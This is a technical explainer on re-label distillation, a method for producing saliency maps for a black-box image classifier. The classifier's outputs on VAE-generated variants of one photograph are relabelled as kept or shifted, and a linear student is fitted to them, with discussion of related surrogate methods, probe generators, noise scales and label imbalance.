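# Distilling an image classifier into a linear model on relabelled synthetic images to find salient regions

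## What the method does and where it came from

Re-label distillation explains a single prediction of an image classifier, a model that takes an image and returns the class it scores as most probable. Suppose a user sends a classifier a photograph of a goldfish in a glass bowl, and it correctly returns "goldfish". The user cannot tell whether the classifier relied on the fish's orange body or on the bowl, since goldfish and bowls often appear together in pictures. The classifier runs on someone else's server, so the user can send it more images and read its outputs but cannot use its weights or gradients. A model with this limited access is called a black box. Re-label distillation works with only this access and produces a saliency map, which scores each pixel's importance for the prediction.

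Hua, Ge and Zhang (2021) presented the method in *Interpret The Predictions Of Deep Networks Via Re-Label Distillation* at ICME, a multimedia conference. The open-access copy, Hua, Ge and Zhang (2024), went online only in September 2024, so its date makes the method look three years newer than it is.

Call the classifier whose prediction needs explaining the target classifier. The recipe then has five steps.

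1. Encode. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that encodes an image as a distribution over short vectors and decodes such vectors into images, encodes the photograph. Hua and colleagues use vectors of 500 numbers.
2. Perturb. Random noise shifts the vector, and the decoder turns each shifted vector (a latent vector) into a new image. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 variants of the photograph, the probe images.
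3. Label. The user sends every probe to the target classifier. A probe that still comes back as "goldfish" gets the label 1 (kept); a probe that comes back as anything else gets 0 (shifted). The user also writes down the probabilities.
4. Train. A two-class linear model, the linear student, takes the pixel values of the probes as input and fits both the labels and the probabilities.
5. Display. The student has one weight for each pixel and colour channel. Laid out in the shape of the photograph, the weights are the saliency map.

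Only the labelling step queries the target classifier, so one map takes about 1,001 queries, one for the photograph and one for each probe. This count excludes training the VAE, which has to be done beforehand on suitable images. Hua and colleagues start from a VAE that is already trained.

### What the classifier returns

Hua and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 and VGG16, two well-known networks trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Networks of this kind compute one raw score for each class they can recognise. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it as

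$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $q_i$ is its probability and $T$ is the "temperature", normally 1. Take three classes with made-up logits: goldfish 5, orange 3, teapot 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities come to about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. At $T = 5$ they come to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. The order stays the same, but the runners-up become much easier to see.

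A second model can be trained on these outputs with either hard or soft targets. A hard target is only the winning class, while a soft target is the probability, or the whole list of probabilities. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) gives the example of a dog picture. The hard target is 1 for dog and 0 for cow, cat and car, while the soft target is 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat, one in a million for cow and one in a billion for car. The small probabilities indicate which classes the network treats as similar.

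When the method explains one prediction, the soft target captures changes in probability that the hard label misses. Suppose a probe lowers the goldfish probability from 0.88 to 0.50, but "goldfish" still ranks first. The hard label is still 1, so only the soft target shows the drop. The method therefore needs a classifier that returns probabilities as well as the name of the winning class. Some interfaces return only the name, which leaves out half of the training signal.

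### Surrogates, and why this one is local

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the target classifier and the student is a linear model. The student is a surrogate model, meaning a simple model that people can inspect in place of the complex one it was trained to imitate.

In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) divide methods for explaining deep networks into visualisation methods (which highlight the parts of an input that strongly influence the output), model distillation, and networks designed to produce their own explanations. Re-label distillation belongs to both of the first two groups because it distils a readable model and then shows that model's weights as a picture.

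A surrogate can approximate its teacher's behaviour across all inputs, which gives a global explanation, or only near one input, which gives a local one. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, still use this distinction to classify methods. They give medical images as the typical use of local explanation, because a clinician wants to know the reason for a particular patient's diagnosis. In their terms, re-label distillation is local and post-hoc, meaning that it explains a finished model without altering it.

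The linear student could hardly imitate the classifier on all images, so the method fits it to variants of one photograph. A linear student computes a weighted sum of pixel values and compares it with a threshold. No single set of weights could recognise goldfish at every size and position, because the same pixel may show fish in one photograph and gravel in another. Hua and colleagues similarly name the nonlinearity of deep networks as an obstacle to finding one interpretable model for the entire classifier. The task is much easier near a single photograph, where the fish stays roughly in place and the student only has to separate variants that remain "goldfish" from variants that do not. Whether a straight boundary separates them well has to be measured in each case.

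### Where the parts came from

The idea of querying a trained network and fitting a readable model to its outputs is about thirty years old. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) treated a trained network as an oracle that could classify any example, and grew a decision tree from the resulting labels. Their algorithm, TREPAN, considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split. When there was too little training data, it generated more examples and used the network to label them. TREPAN used nothing from inside the network, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it would work just as well on other opaque models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

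They also distinguished accuracy, the share of test examples that the tree classifies correctly, from fidelity, the share on which the tree agrees with the network, right or wrong. Across four data sets, the fidelity of their trees ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. Fidelity is the measure that matters for an explanation, because a surrogate that is right where the network is wrong does not describe what the network does.

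TREPAN's method of generating examples does not work for photographs. It drew each feature's value separately, from the values that feature takes in the training data, subject to the splits already made higher up the tree. Its data sets had between 13 and 64 features, and for data such as heart patients' records this method produces passable fictional patients. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the size that Hua and colleagues use, has 150,528 features, and drawing each one separately produces visual noise. Much of the difference between re-label distillation and its 1990s predecessor is a better source of synthetic examples.

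The word "distillation" comes from work with a different purpose. Hinton and colleagues wanted to replace a large network, or an average of several, with a small "student" network that needed less computation. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing that this was possible, and added the idea of training the student on softened probabilities. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller, unregularised one made 146. The same small network made 74 when trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In another version, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one bias term, the student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

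Hinton and colleagues got their best results from a weighted mix of soft targets and hard labels, with less weight on the hard labels. In their digit experiments, the hard labels were the true answers. Hua and colleagues keep the mix, but in re-label distillation both kinds of target come from the target classifier, and the student is trained only to agree with it. The method would therefore explain a prediction of "goldfish" even if the fish in the bowl were really a small carp.

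Most distillation research has kept to the original purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) presents it chiefly as a way to get large models onto phones and other small devices. Liu and colleagues are among those who have used it for explanation. They distilled an image network into an ordinary decision tree and reported trees about 1 to 5% more accurate than trees of the same depth trained without a teacher. Their explanation was global, with one tree for the whole network, and they tested it on 28 by 28 pixel digit images and Connect-4 positions.

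Two years earlier, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had introduced the local version, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains a single prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around that input. Because it doesn't try to describe the whole model, it can be used on classifiers far too complicated for a readable global surrogate. It became the standard point of comparison for later methods of this type, and Hua and colleagues compare their method with it.

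The most closely related method is *DeepVID* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019), which brought the pieces together. It uses a VAE to generate neighbours of the image in question, then uses the network's outputs on those neighbours as distillation targets to train a small local model, such as a linear one, that people can inspect visually. Wang and colleagues argued that the VAE's variants are good probes of the network's behaviour near the original image because they differ from it in small and meaningful ways.

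Most of the five steps are familiar from DeepVID, but Hua and colleagues added the relabelling. Every probe that the target classifier no longer classes as a goldfish gets the label 0, whether it has become an orange, a lemon or another kind of fish. The student therefore has only two classes, which suits a saliency map because there is a single boundary and a single map. A linear student with 1,000 classes, as in the standard ImageNet task, would have about 150 million weights and a separate map for every class. The drawback of relabelling is that the labels no longer record what the goldfish became.

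It is hard to say how much the relabelling improves the maps. Hua and colleagues do not report results for their method without the relabelling. They cite DeepVID where they introduce their synthetic images, but it is not among the eight methods they compare with their own.

### The question a map answers

Ras and colleagues caution that people interpret heatmaps differently, especially when they do not know which method produced them. A map from re-label distillation shows specifically which of the generator's pixel changes to a given image go with a change in the target classifier's prediction.

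The linear model's weights show only which regions are associated with the classifier's prediction across the synthetic images. If the VAE never produces a variant without the bowl, these images provide no evidence about what the classifier would do without it, so a low weight there doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on the bowl. The decoder also changes many pixels at once. If the bowl's rim fades whenever the fish does, the linear model has little basis for determining which of the two the classifier responded to. The weights also relate to the classifier's own prediction, which may be wrong.

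The method does not show how the network computes its answer, because the student is trained only on the probes and the network's outputs. Hua and colleagues write of understanding the decision-making process of deep networks, which is more than their method can provide. If two networks with quite different layers returned the same probabilities for the photograph and all 1,000 probes, the method would produce the same map for both, given the same training run.

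## Generating the probe images

If the probe images barely differ from one another or look nothing like the classifier's training data, no later step can correct the saliency map.

### How the VAE makes variants

Given a photograph, the encoder outputs two numbers for each coordinate of the latent vector: a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, or spread. Each probe starts from a random draw around the means, which Hua and colleagues write (with $\Sigma$ for the spread) as

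$$z_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i * \sigma$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh list of 500 random numbers for probe $i$, and the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. If a coordinate has mean 1.2 and spread 0.3, a noise value of −0.5 moves it to 1.05. The decoder then turns the vector $z_i$ into an image.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise the sum of two terms. The reconstruction term measures how far the decoded image is from the photograph that went in. The other term measures how far the encoder's distribution for that photograph is from a fixed reference distribution, the prior, which is normally a standard normal with mean 0 and spread 1. Hua and colleagues leave the exact form of this term open. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here works out to

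$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

This term is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. The coordinate in the example contributes about 1.47, but would contribute only 0.72 if its spread were 1. Training therefore produces a narrow spread only where the extra precision reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases this term. A coordinate that carries no information ends up with a mean near 0 and a spread near 1, and changing it hardly affects the picture.

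The formula multiplies the noise by the spread so that coordinates to which the picture is very sensitive get smaller nudges than the others. The prior term also keeps the latent space free of gaps. Without it, training could place photographs at isolated points, and the vectors between them might not decode to recognisable images.

### What Hua and colleagues specify

The VAE reduces each photograph from 150,528 pixel values to 500 latent coordinates, a compression of about 300 to 1. Hua and colleagues do not give the distribution or scale of the noise, the VAE's architecture, or any measure of how well it reconstructs photographs. They write that the clarity of the synthetic images "is not our focus" and that they prefer meaningful images of different categories.

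Hua and colleagues don't give the noise scale, and this omission matters more than it seems. VAEs normally use standard normal noise, which fits the paper's description of sampling from the latent representation. But VAE training also trains the decoder to reproduce the original photograph from exactly these samples, as the paper says. A good VAE with standard noise would therefore generate 1,000 near-copies of the goldfish, and the classifier would label nearly all of them "goldfish".

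Yet the published plot of probes for ResNet50 contains both labels. Either the noise was larger, or the VAE's reconstructions were inaccurate enough for some probes to change class without larger noise. In the second case, the map would partly show which pixels the VAE reconstructs badly. The published details don't show which explanation is right, so anyone repeating the work has to choose a noise scale and test it.

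### Checking the reconstruction first

Before generating any probes, the user should set the noise to zero, decode the means and check that the target classifier still returns "goldfish" for the resulting image. This takes one query.

If the classifier predicts a different class for the VAE's reconstruction than for the original photograph, the VAE is no use for that photograph. The labels compare each probe with the prediction for the original, so the sample would be centred on the wrong side of the boundary and most probes would be labelled 0. The few labelled 1 would be images in which the noise happened to restore something the VAE had lost.

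VAEs can easily fail this check because their images are blurry. When the latent vector does not determine exactly where each scale on the fish falls, the decoder minimises its squared error by outputting the average of the possible textures, which is a smooth patch. Images of a dog breed that the classifier recognises by its coat may therefore fail, while images of a goldfish may still pass because its colour and outline are distinctive.

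Reconstruction is also worse on new photographs. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) tests a related kind of autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs, and reports a root-mean-square error of 20.3 on training images and 45.1 on test images. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the paper's other experiments suggest, the test error is about 18% of the full range. The test error is the relevant one because the photograph a user wants to explain is usually new to the generator.

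The user should record the probability as well as the class. If "goldfish" falls from 0.88 to 0.45 but still ranks first, the VAE erased something that supported the prediction. No probe will contain that detail, so the map cannot show it. If the probability falls only to 0.87, the lost detail mattered little, at least when the rest of the picture is present.

A VAE with more latent coordinates, or one trained on images closer to the photograph, may pass where the first one failed. Another possible fix, which Hua and colleagues do not use, is to add only the change in the decoder's output to the original photograph. With zero noise, this returns the photograph exactly. It can leave ghosts, though. If the decoded fish moves left, for example, the sharp original fish stays faintly visible where it was.

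### Choosing the noise scale

It helps to add an explicit multiplier $s$ to the formula, so that $z_i = \mu + s\,\varepsilon_i * \sigma$. When $s$ is close to zero, every probe is a near-copy of the photograph and the prediction never changes, so the student has no boundary to learn. When $s$ is very large, the decoded images lose the fish, the bowl and the composition, and the prediction changes every time for reasons unrelated to this photograph.

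The usable range of noise scales can be narrow. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added random noise to an image's pixels and counted how often a classifier misclassified the noisy copies. It got about 50% wrong with uniform noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, and 85% wrong with noise of up to 0.06. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.04, it got only about 25 of 1,000 copies right. Latent noise behaves differently because the decoder turns it into smooth changes of shape and colour, but a user who guesses the scale without testing it could still easily miss the usable range.

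Kiourti and colleagues also noticed that the noisy copies all lay at about the same distance from the original. The same happens in a 500-dimensional latent space. The length of a vector of 500 standard normal numbers averages about 22.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Measured in units of the spread, 1,000 probes at a single scale therefore lie in a thin shell around the photograph, with almost none close to it. Drawing $s$ at random from a range places the probes at many different distances.

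Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, use a related method that adds noise to copies of the photograph and then removes it with a generative model. They choose the amount of noise at random for each copy, between 0.1 and 0.7 on the model's noise schedule, and found this mixture of levels crucial for capturing both coarse and fine features.

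Published scales rarely transfer between generators. *LatentExplainer* (2024) moves one VAE coordinate at a time from −3 to 3, in units of the prior's standard deviation. For the coordinate with mean 1.2 and spread 0.3, −3 is 14 spreads below the mean. The same paper uses strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 for one diffusion model and from 1 to 5 for another.

Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, describe a trade-off between keeping probes local, meaning close enough to the original to be relevant to its prediction, and making them diverse enough to reach the nearby decision boundaries. They lacked the resources for a systematic search, so they generated samples at various settings and picked the best by eye.

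A small pilot is a better way to choose the scale than judging by eye alone. The user can generate 50 probes at each of four scales, say 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and send all 200 to the classifier. The final probes should use scales at which predictions have begun to change but the images are still recognisable variants of the photograph. The target share of changed predictions depends on how the student uses the labels.

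### Other generators

The generator determines which image features can change, and which can change independently. A VAE alters the whole image at once, along directions learned from its training data, so the user has no direct way to vary a fishbowl without changing the fish.

An adversarial autoencoder adds a discriminator to the encoder and decoder, a network trained to recognize latent vectors that look like draws from the prior. ABELE, the method of Guidotti and colleagues, discards latent vectors that the discriminator scores below 0.5. Random noise can produce a sample with only one label, so ABELE instead uses a genetic algorithm to search for a sample in which some images keep the original prediction and others get a different one. However, the search has to query the classifier as it runs.

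In ABELE, Guidotti and colleagues fit a decision tree to the latent vectors, whereas Hua and colleagues fit a linear model to pixels. The tree matched random forests more closely than LIME's linear model did, but LIME was slightly more faithful to deep networks on average. ABELE and LIME use different surrogates as well as different probes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the generator. The images were also small, at most 32 by 32 pixels, and needed only 4 to 16 latent coordinates.

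A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. GANs tend to produce sharper images than VAEs, but a standard GAN has no encoder, so the user must first search for a latent vector that reproduces the photograph. Kiourti and colleagues avoid this search by training a new GAN for every image. Their training loss rewards images that keep the original class, which suits their test of whether explanations stay stable. This loss would be useless for re-label distillation, because no probe would get the label 0.

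Inpainting gives the user far more control. The user masks part of the photograph, and a generator fills the masked area with plausible content, leaving the rest untouched. For example, the user can change the bowl without changing the fish.

LIME normally covers regions of an image with flat colour. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) introduced LILI, a version that instead fills the regions using LaMa, a fairly small inpainting network with 27 million parameters. They measured realism by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the internal features a network computes for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. LaMa scored 6.7 and LIME's flat colour 30.5. DeepFill, an older inpainting network, scored 56.5, so a poor generator can be less realistic than a flat patch.

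A good inpainter can restore a masked object if part of it is still visible. In one photograph, Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips but left slivers of their edges showing, and LaMa painted the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence hardly changed, so LIME would have rated the rose hips as unimportant. Enlarging the mask by 8 pixels removed them, and the confidence dropped. On a test of explanation quality where lower scores are better, though, an enlargement of 3 pixels gave the best average over 100 images, −1.82 against −1.63 for ordinary LIME.

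That gain is modest, and LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation instead of LIME's 4. Its explanations were also slightly less repeatable. LILI scored 0.85 and LIME 0.89 on a scale where 1 means that repeated runs rank the regions identically.

Lindl and colleagues considered using diffusion models for the filling but judged them too slow for the roughly 1,000 images that each explanation needs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step and can make a variant of a photograph by adding some noise and then removing it. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025) argues that text-to-image diffusion models can handle scenes with several objects, whereas GAN-based explainers are limited to simple, single concepts and typically need a new model for each classifier.

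Diffusion models also have limitations. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint regions so that they resemble the classifier's second-choice class. It restricts the test to suitable classes because Stable Diffusion fails to capture some of the finer distinctions in ImageNet. It also repaints no more than 50% of the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often produced the second class by adding another object, which gives no information about the object already there.

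### Surrogates built on diffusion models

POMELO, by Ademi and colleagues, comes closest to re-label distillation with a modern generator. It keeps LIME's linear surrogate but lets the generator change the entire image. The researchers tried two generators.

One generator is a normalizing flow, a network that maps images to latent vectors and back exactly. The sampler mixes the photograph's latent vector with a random one, in equal parts on average. This works on the small celebrity portraits used in the paper, where a point halfway between two faces is still a face. With ImageNet, the point halfway between a goldfish and a random photograph may not produce a recognisable image.

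The other generator is a diffusion model that first converts the photograph into noise deterministically. Exactly reversing this process would recover the photograph with very little error. Ademi and colleagues instead add a little randomness at each of 50 reverse steps, at a strength of 0.4, where 0 reproduces the original and 1 is the ordinary random process. Both generators should pass the reconstruction check much more easily than a VAE that produces blurry images.

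They then divide the portrait into a few dozen segments and calculate how much each segment changed in each probe. They fit a linear model to predict the classifier's probability from these amounts, using 800 probes per explanation. This model has far fewer weights than a student with one weight per pixel and colour channel. However, its inputs measure only how much a segment changed, so blond hair that turned black could count the same as blond hair that turned brown.

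The realism score was the distance between each kind of image and the training data, measured in the internal features of a network trained on the same portraits. A lower score means the images are closer to the training data.

| Images given to the network | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Flow variants | 398 |
| Unaltered portraits | 413 |
| Diffusion variants | 415 |
| Portraits with inpainted segments | 418 |
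| Segments in their mean colour | 423 |
| Blurred segments | 496 |
| Grey segments | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 640 |
| Black segments | 717 |
| Pure random noise | 1,388 |

The network scored portraits with blacked-out segments as less portrait-like than CIFAR-10's photographs of aeroplanes and cats. But portraits with segments filled with their own mean colour scored almost as well as the generated variants. Artificial probes therefore differ in how unrealistic they are, which is consistent with the middling FID of flat colour in LILI's tests. The flow variants scored better than real portraits, perhaps because generated faces are more average than real ones.

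Generating 1,000 probes on one graphics card took about 2 seconds with simple patches, 5 with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model. The portraits measured 64 by 64 pixels, and a 224 by 224 image has about 12 times as many pixels. Like a VAE, the generator also needs the classifier's training data or similar data, which a user who can only query the classifier may not have.

The classifier in these tests identified hair colour, and the explanations from both generators matched hand-drawn outlines of the hair better than LIME's did. This shows that the explanations agree with what people expect, but Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that they describe the classifier.

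FreeMCG, the method of Kim and colleagues, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025, works on larger images, 256 by 256 pixels, from ImageNet and from a collection of chest X-rays. It cuts the cost of diffusion by estimating each clean image in one denoising step instead of 50. It doesn't fit a surrogate at all. For $K$ probes $x^{(k)}$ with average $\bar{x}$, it calculates

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(x^{(k)}-\bar{x}\right)\left(f(x^{(k)})-\bar{f}\right)^{\top}(e_c - p)$$

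where $f$ gives the classifier's logits, $\bar{f}$ is their average over the probes, $p$ is the list of probabilities for the original photograph, and $e_c$ is a list with 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the last factor is (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1). A pixel therefore scores high if it rises and falls with the logit of the predicted class and against the others. The entries of this factor always sum to zero, so log-probabilities give the same result as logits, and an interface that returns accurate probabilities is enough.

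Kim and colleagues removed pixels in order of the importance each method assigned them. On both image collections, they found that the classifier's predictions fell faster with FreeMCG's maps than with those of three gradient-based methods. Neither they nor Ademi and colleagues tested a linear student with one weight per pixel on diffusion probes, so it is still unknown how much a better generator would improve Hua and colleagues' method.

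### Should the probes look real?

The main argument for realistic probes is that a classifier's behaviour on unusual images may reveal little about its behaviour on ordinary ones. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* makes this objection to removing features from an input, since the altered input is unlike the model's training data. Ademi and colleagues found that blacking out segments of portraits made the classifier more likely to predict "black hair", so a saliency map made from those probes would partly reflect the classifier's response to the added black. They add that attackers can exploit LIME's unnatural probes to manipulate its explanations.

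Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) offer some experimental support in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*. They trained a random forest on two interlocking crescents of points and fitted linear surrogates around 50 of them. As the artificial samples became more like the real data, the surrogates came closer to those fitted on real data. They concede that this may seem "somewhat trivial", and it assumes that the surrogate fitted on real data is the right one. In tests on photographs, they gave more weight to probes that were similar to the original by a measure based on human vision. The maps for a photograph and a distorted copy of it then agreed better, though maps that agree could still be wrong.

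*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Prediction* (2025) goes further in the same direction and derives the explanation directly from the data distribution.

The case against realistic probes is that a generator trained on real data reproduces the coincidences in that data. Ademi and colleagues themselves give the example of a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. The generator would always change hair and eyes together, and the map would highlight both, even for a classifier that used only hair.

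FreeMCG's mathematics makes the point exact. Kim and colleagues prove that when the probes lie close together,

$$g \approx C\,\nabla \log p_c$$

where $\nabla \log p_c$ is the classifier's true sensitivity to each pixel, which a user without the gradients cannot see, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels across the probes. If a pixel in the bowl never changes, its row in $C$ is all zeros and its score is zero, however much the classifier relies on it. If a pixel on the bowl's rim always changes by the same amount as one on the fish, their rows are identical and so are their scores, even if the classifier ignores the fish. A linear student faces the same difficulty.

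Researchers who explain text classifiers have run into this problem too. *LIME-LLM* (2026) criticises a method that lets a language model paraphrase the input freely, because each paraphrase changes several things and it is unclear which change had the effect. *LIME-LLM* instead applies one chosen mask to each sample and has the language model fill in only the masked part. Inpainting works in much the same way on images, filling in only the masked region.

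*DEPICT* deliberately separates concepts that usually appear together. It starts from images whose concepts are labelled, for example in captions, shuffles one concept among the images and generates new images from the altered descriptions with a diffusion model. In principle it could produce goldfish without bowls, if the diffusion model can generate them. But it ranks concepts over a whole data set and does not explain individual photographs.

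Ademi and colleagues defend the highlighted eyes as useful for finding bugs, since they alert the user to a correlation in the data. They write that POMELO "explains the model and the underlying data distribution together", which is fair as long as the user knows it. Re-label distillation with a VAE is suited to studying how the classifier responds to the variation in its usual inputs, which requires realistic probes. To test whether the classifier would still output "goldfish" without the bowl, the user needs a picture without the bowl, even an odd-looking one, and can run a few extra queries with the bowl inpainted or covered.

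To find regions that the probes never tested, users can compute each pixel's standard deviation over the 1,000 probes and display the result as an image, where those regions appear nearly black. This requires no queries to the classifier.

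## Labelling each probe by whether the prediction changes

The user now labels each probe as kept (1) or shifted (0). Hua and colleagues define the label of probe $x'_i$ as

$$y'_i = \begin{cases} 1, & f(x'_i) = f(x) \\ 0, & f(x'_i) \neq f(x) \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $f$ returns the most probable class.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) uses the same split in LORE, a method for tables of personal data such as loan applications. The classifiers it explained had only two outcomes, so a changed decision could only be the opposite one. With 1,000 classes, a probe labelled 0 could have been assigned to any of the other 999.

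### What the label keeps and what it loses

Take two made-up probes of the goldfish photograph. In probe A, no class outside the three named ones has a probability above 0.20.

| | Goldfish | Orange | Tench | All other classes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Probe B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

Probe B gets the 0 even though the classifier gives "goldfish" a higher probability for B than for A. The label depends only on the sign of the margin, which is the probability of "goldfish" minus that of the most likely other class. The margin is +0.10 for A and −0.05 for B. If the probability of "goldfish" is above 0.5, the classifier always predicts it. Below that, the prediction depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. With 1,000 classes, "goldfish" could in principle be the prediction with a probability barely above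 0.001.

In return, the student has to learn only one boundary, between "goldfish" and everything else. That boundary may not be flat, even if the logits were exactly linear in the pixels near this photograph. The "goldfish" logit would then be higher than the "orange" logit on one side of a flat boundary, higher than the "tench" logit on one side of a second, and so on for all 999 other classes. The probes with label 1 lie on the goldfish side of all these boundaries, in a region with many faces. A linear student has a single flat boundary, so it can match this region well only if one face accounts for most of the changes. If half the shifted probes became oranges because the fins faded, and the other half became tench because the colour did, the student's weights would blend the two effects.

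The user can check for this by counting how often each class is the top prediction among the shifted probes, which takes no further queries. If one class accounts for nearly all of them, the relabelling has lost very little information.

### The share of shifted probes

Hua and colleagues do not report for how many of their 1,000 probes the prediction changed. They conclude that the probes are "sortable" from a plot made with t-SNE, a technique that arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay together. But t-SNE distorts the space, so two groups that look separate in the plot may lack the flat boundary in pixel space that a linear student needs to separate them.

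If 990 probes keep their class and 10 change, a student that always outputs "kept" agrees with 99% of the labels and has learned nothing. A rough calculation shows how much precision the imbalance costs. The student has to estimate how the average shifted probe differs from the average kept one, and the random error in such a difference is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

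where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of kept and shifted probes. Compared with an even split of 1,000 probes, a split of 800 to 200 raises the error by only 25%, while 990 to 10 makes it five times as large. A share of shifted probes anywhere between 20% and 80% is therefore good enough.

If the share falls outside that range, the first remedy is to use a different noise scale, which should already be known from the pilot. If almost every probe shifts at every scale, the VAE has probably failed the reconstruction check.

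The user can also reweight the probes. With 990 kept and 10 shifted probes, weighting each shifted probe 99 times as heavily as a kept one gives both groups equal influence. This prevents the shifted probes from having almost no effect on the student, but it adds no information about them. Each of the ten now has 5% of the total weight, so one odd image can visibly change the map.

LORE balances its examples by running a genetic search twice, once to find 500 examples near the original with the same decision and once to find 500 with a different decision. ABELE later adopted this genetic search. Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE's method with simpler neighbourhoods on records of income, credit and criminal risk. Fidelity, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.904 for real neighbours topped up with random examples, 0.965 when they duplicated examples to balance the outcomes, and 0.993 for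 LORE. These figures overstate fidelity because the researchers measured agreement on the examples they had used to train the surrogate, a decision tree, and a tree can easily memorise duplicates. On the record being explained, plain duplication scored slightly higher than LORE, with 0.968 against 0.962.

A third remedy is to move the whole sample to the boundary. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out that sampling around the explained example does not guarantee examples of both classes. Their method searches in growing spheres around the example until it finds a point that the classifier labels differently, then draws the training sample around that point. Fidelity close to the explained example rose from 0.67 with LIME to 0.85 on a credit data set, and from 0.85 to 0.98 on a tennis data set. Tuning LIME to give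 more weight to nearby samples hardly helped. However, this version of LIME draws its samples from the whole data distribution. Re-label distillation already samples near the photograph, so it probably has less to gain.

For photographs, the search should take place in the latent space. In pixel space, the nearest image that the classifier labels differently is often a copy of the photograph with invisible changes, from which the student would learn nothing about fins or bowls. The search can start from a single shifted probe from the pilot. The user decodes the latent vector halfway between that probe and the photograph, queries the classifier, and keeps the half of the line where the class changes. Repeating this for ten queries narrows the line to about a thousandth of its length. If the boundary there is roughly flat, new probes drawn around that point will split about evenly between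 the two labels.

Guidotti and colleagues' ABELE moves through latent space in a similar way to show a user how an image turns into a counterexample. One counterexample for a handwritten nine has a gap in its upper loop, and the classifier labels it a four.

However, moving the sample changes what the map means. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) stresses that the neighbourhood determines which part of the classifier's behaviour the surrogate imitates. Probes centred on the border with "orange" show what separates goldfish from oranges there, which may differ from what matters around the original photograph, so it is better to try adjusting the noise scale first.

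### Classes that look alike

ImageNet has separate classes for the Alaskan malamute, the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which many people could not tell apart. Classifiers have trouble telling them apart too. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) tried to illustrate what a classifier had learned about malamutes, but the resulting images got average probabilities of 0.14 for malamute, 0.16 for husky and 0.37 for Eskimo dog.

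For a photograph with probabilities this close, a trivial change to the coat can change a probe's label from 1 to 0. The map will then show what makes the classifier's prediction switch from one sled dog to another, even though the share of probes with changed predictions may look reasonable. A user who wanted to know why the classifier predicted a dog at all could easily misread the map.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the questions "Why Husky?", "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and "Why Dog?". The relabelling rule can be adapted to each.

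For "Why Dog?", the user groups the dog breeds and labels a probe 1 if its top class is any of them. Elisha and colleagues take their groups from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and require at least five classes in each. For example, sports car, cab and limousine fall under "car". If the classifier outputs probabilities, the user can instead add them up across the group and label the probe 1 if the sum exceeds 0.5. The two rules can disagree. If three breeds have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 and "dogsled" has 0.30, the first rule labels the probe 0 because the top class is not a dog, while the second labels it 1 because the breeds sum to 0.60.

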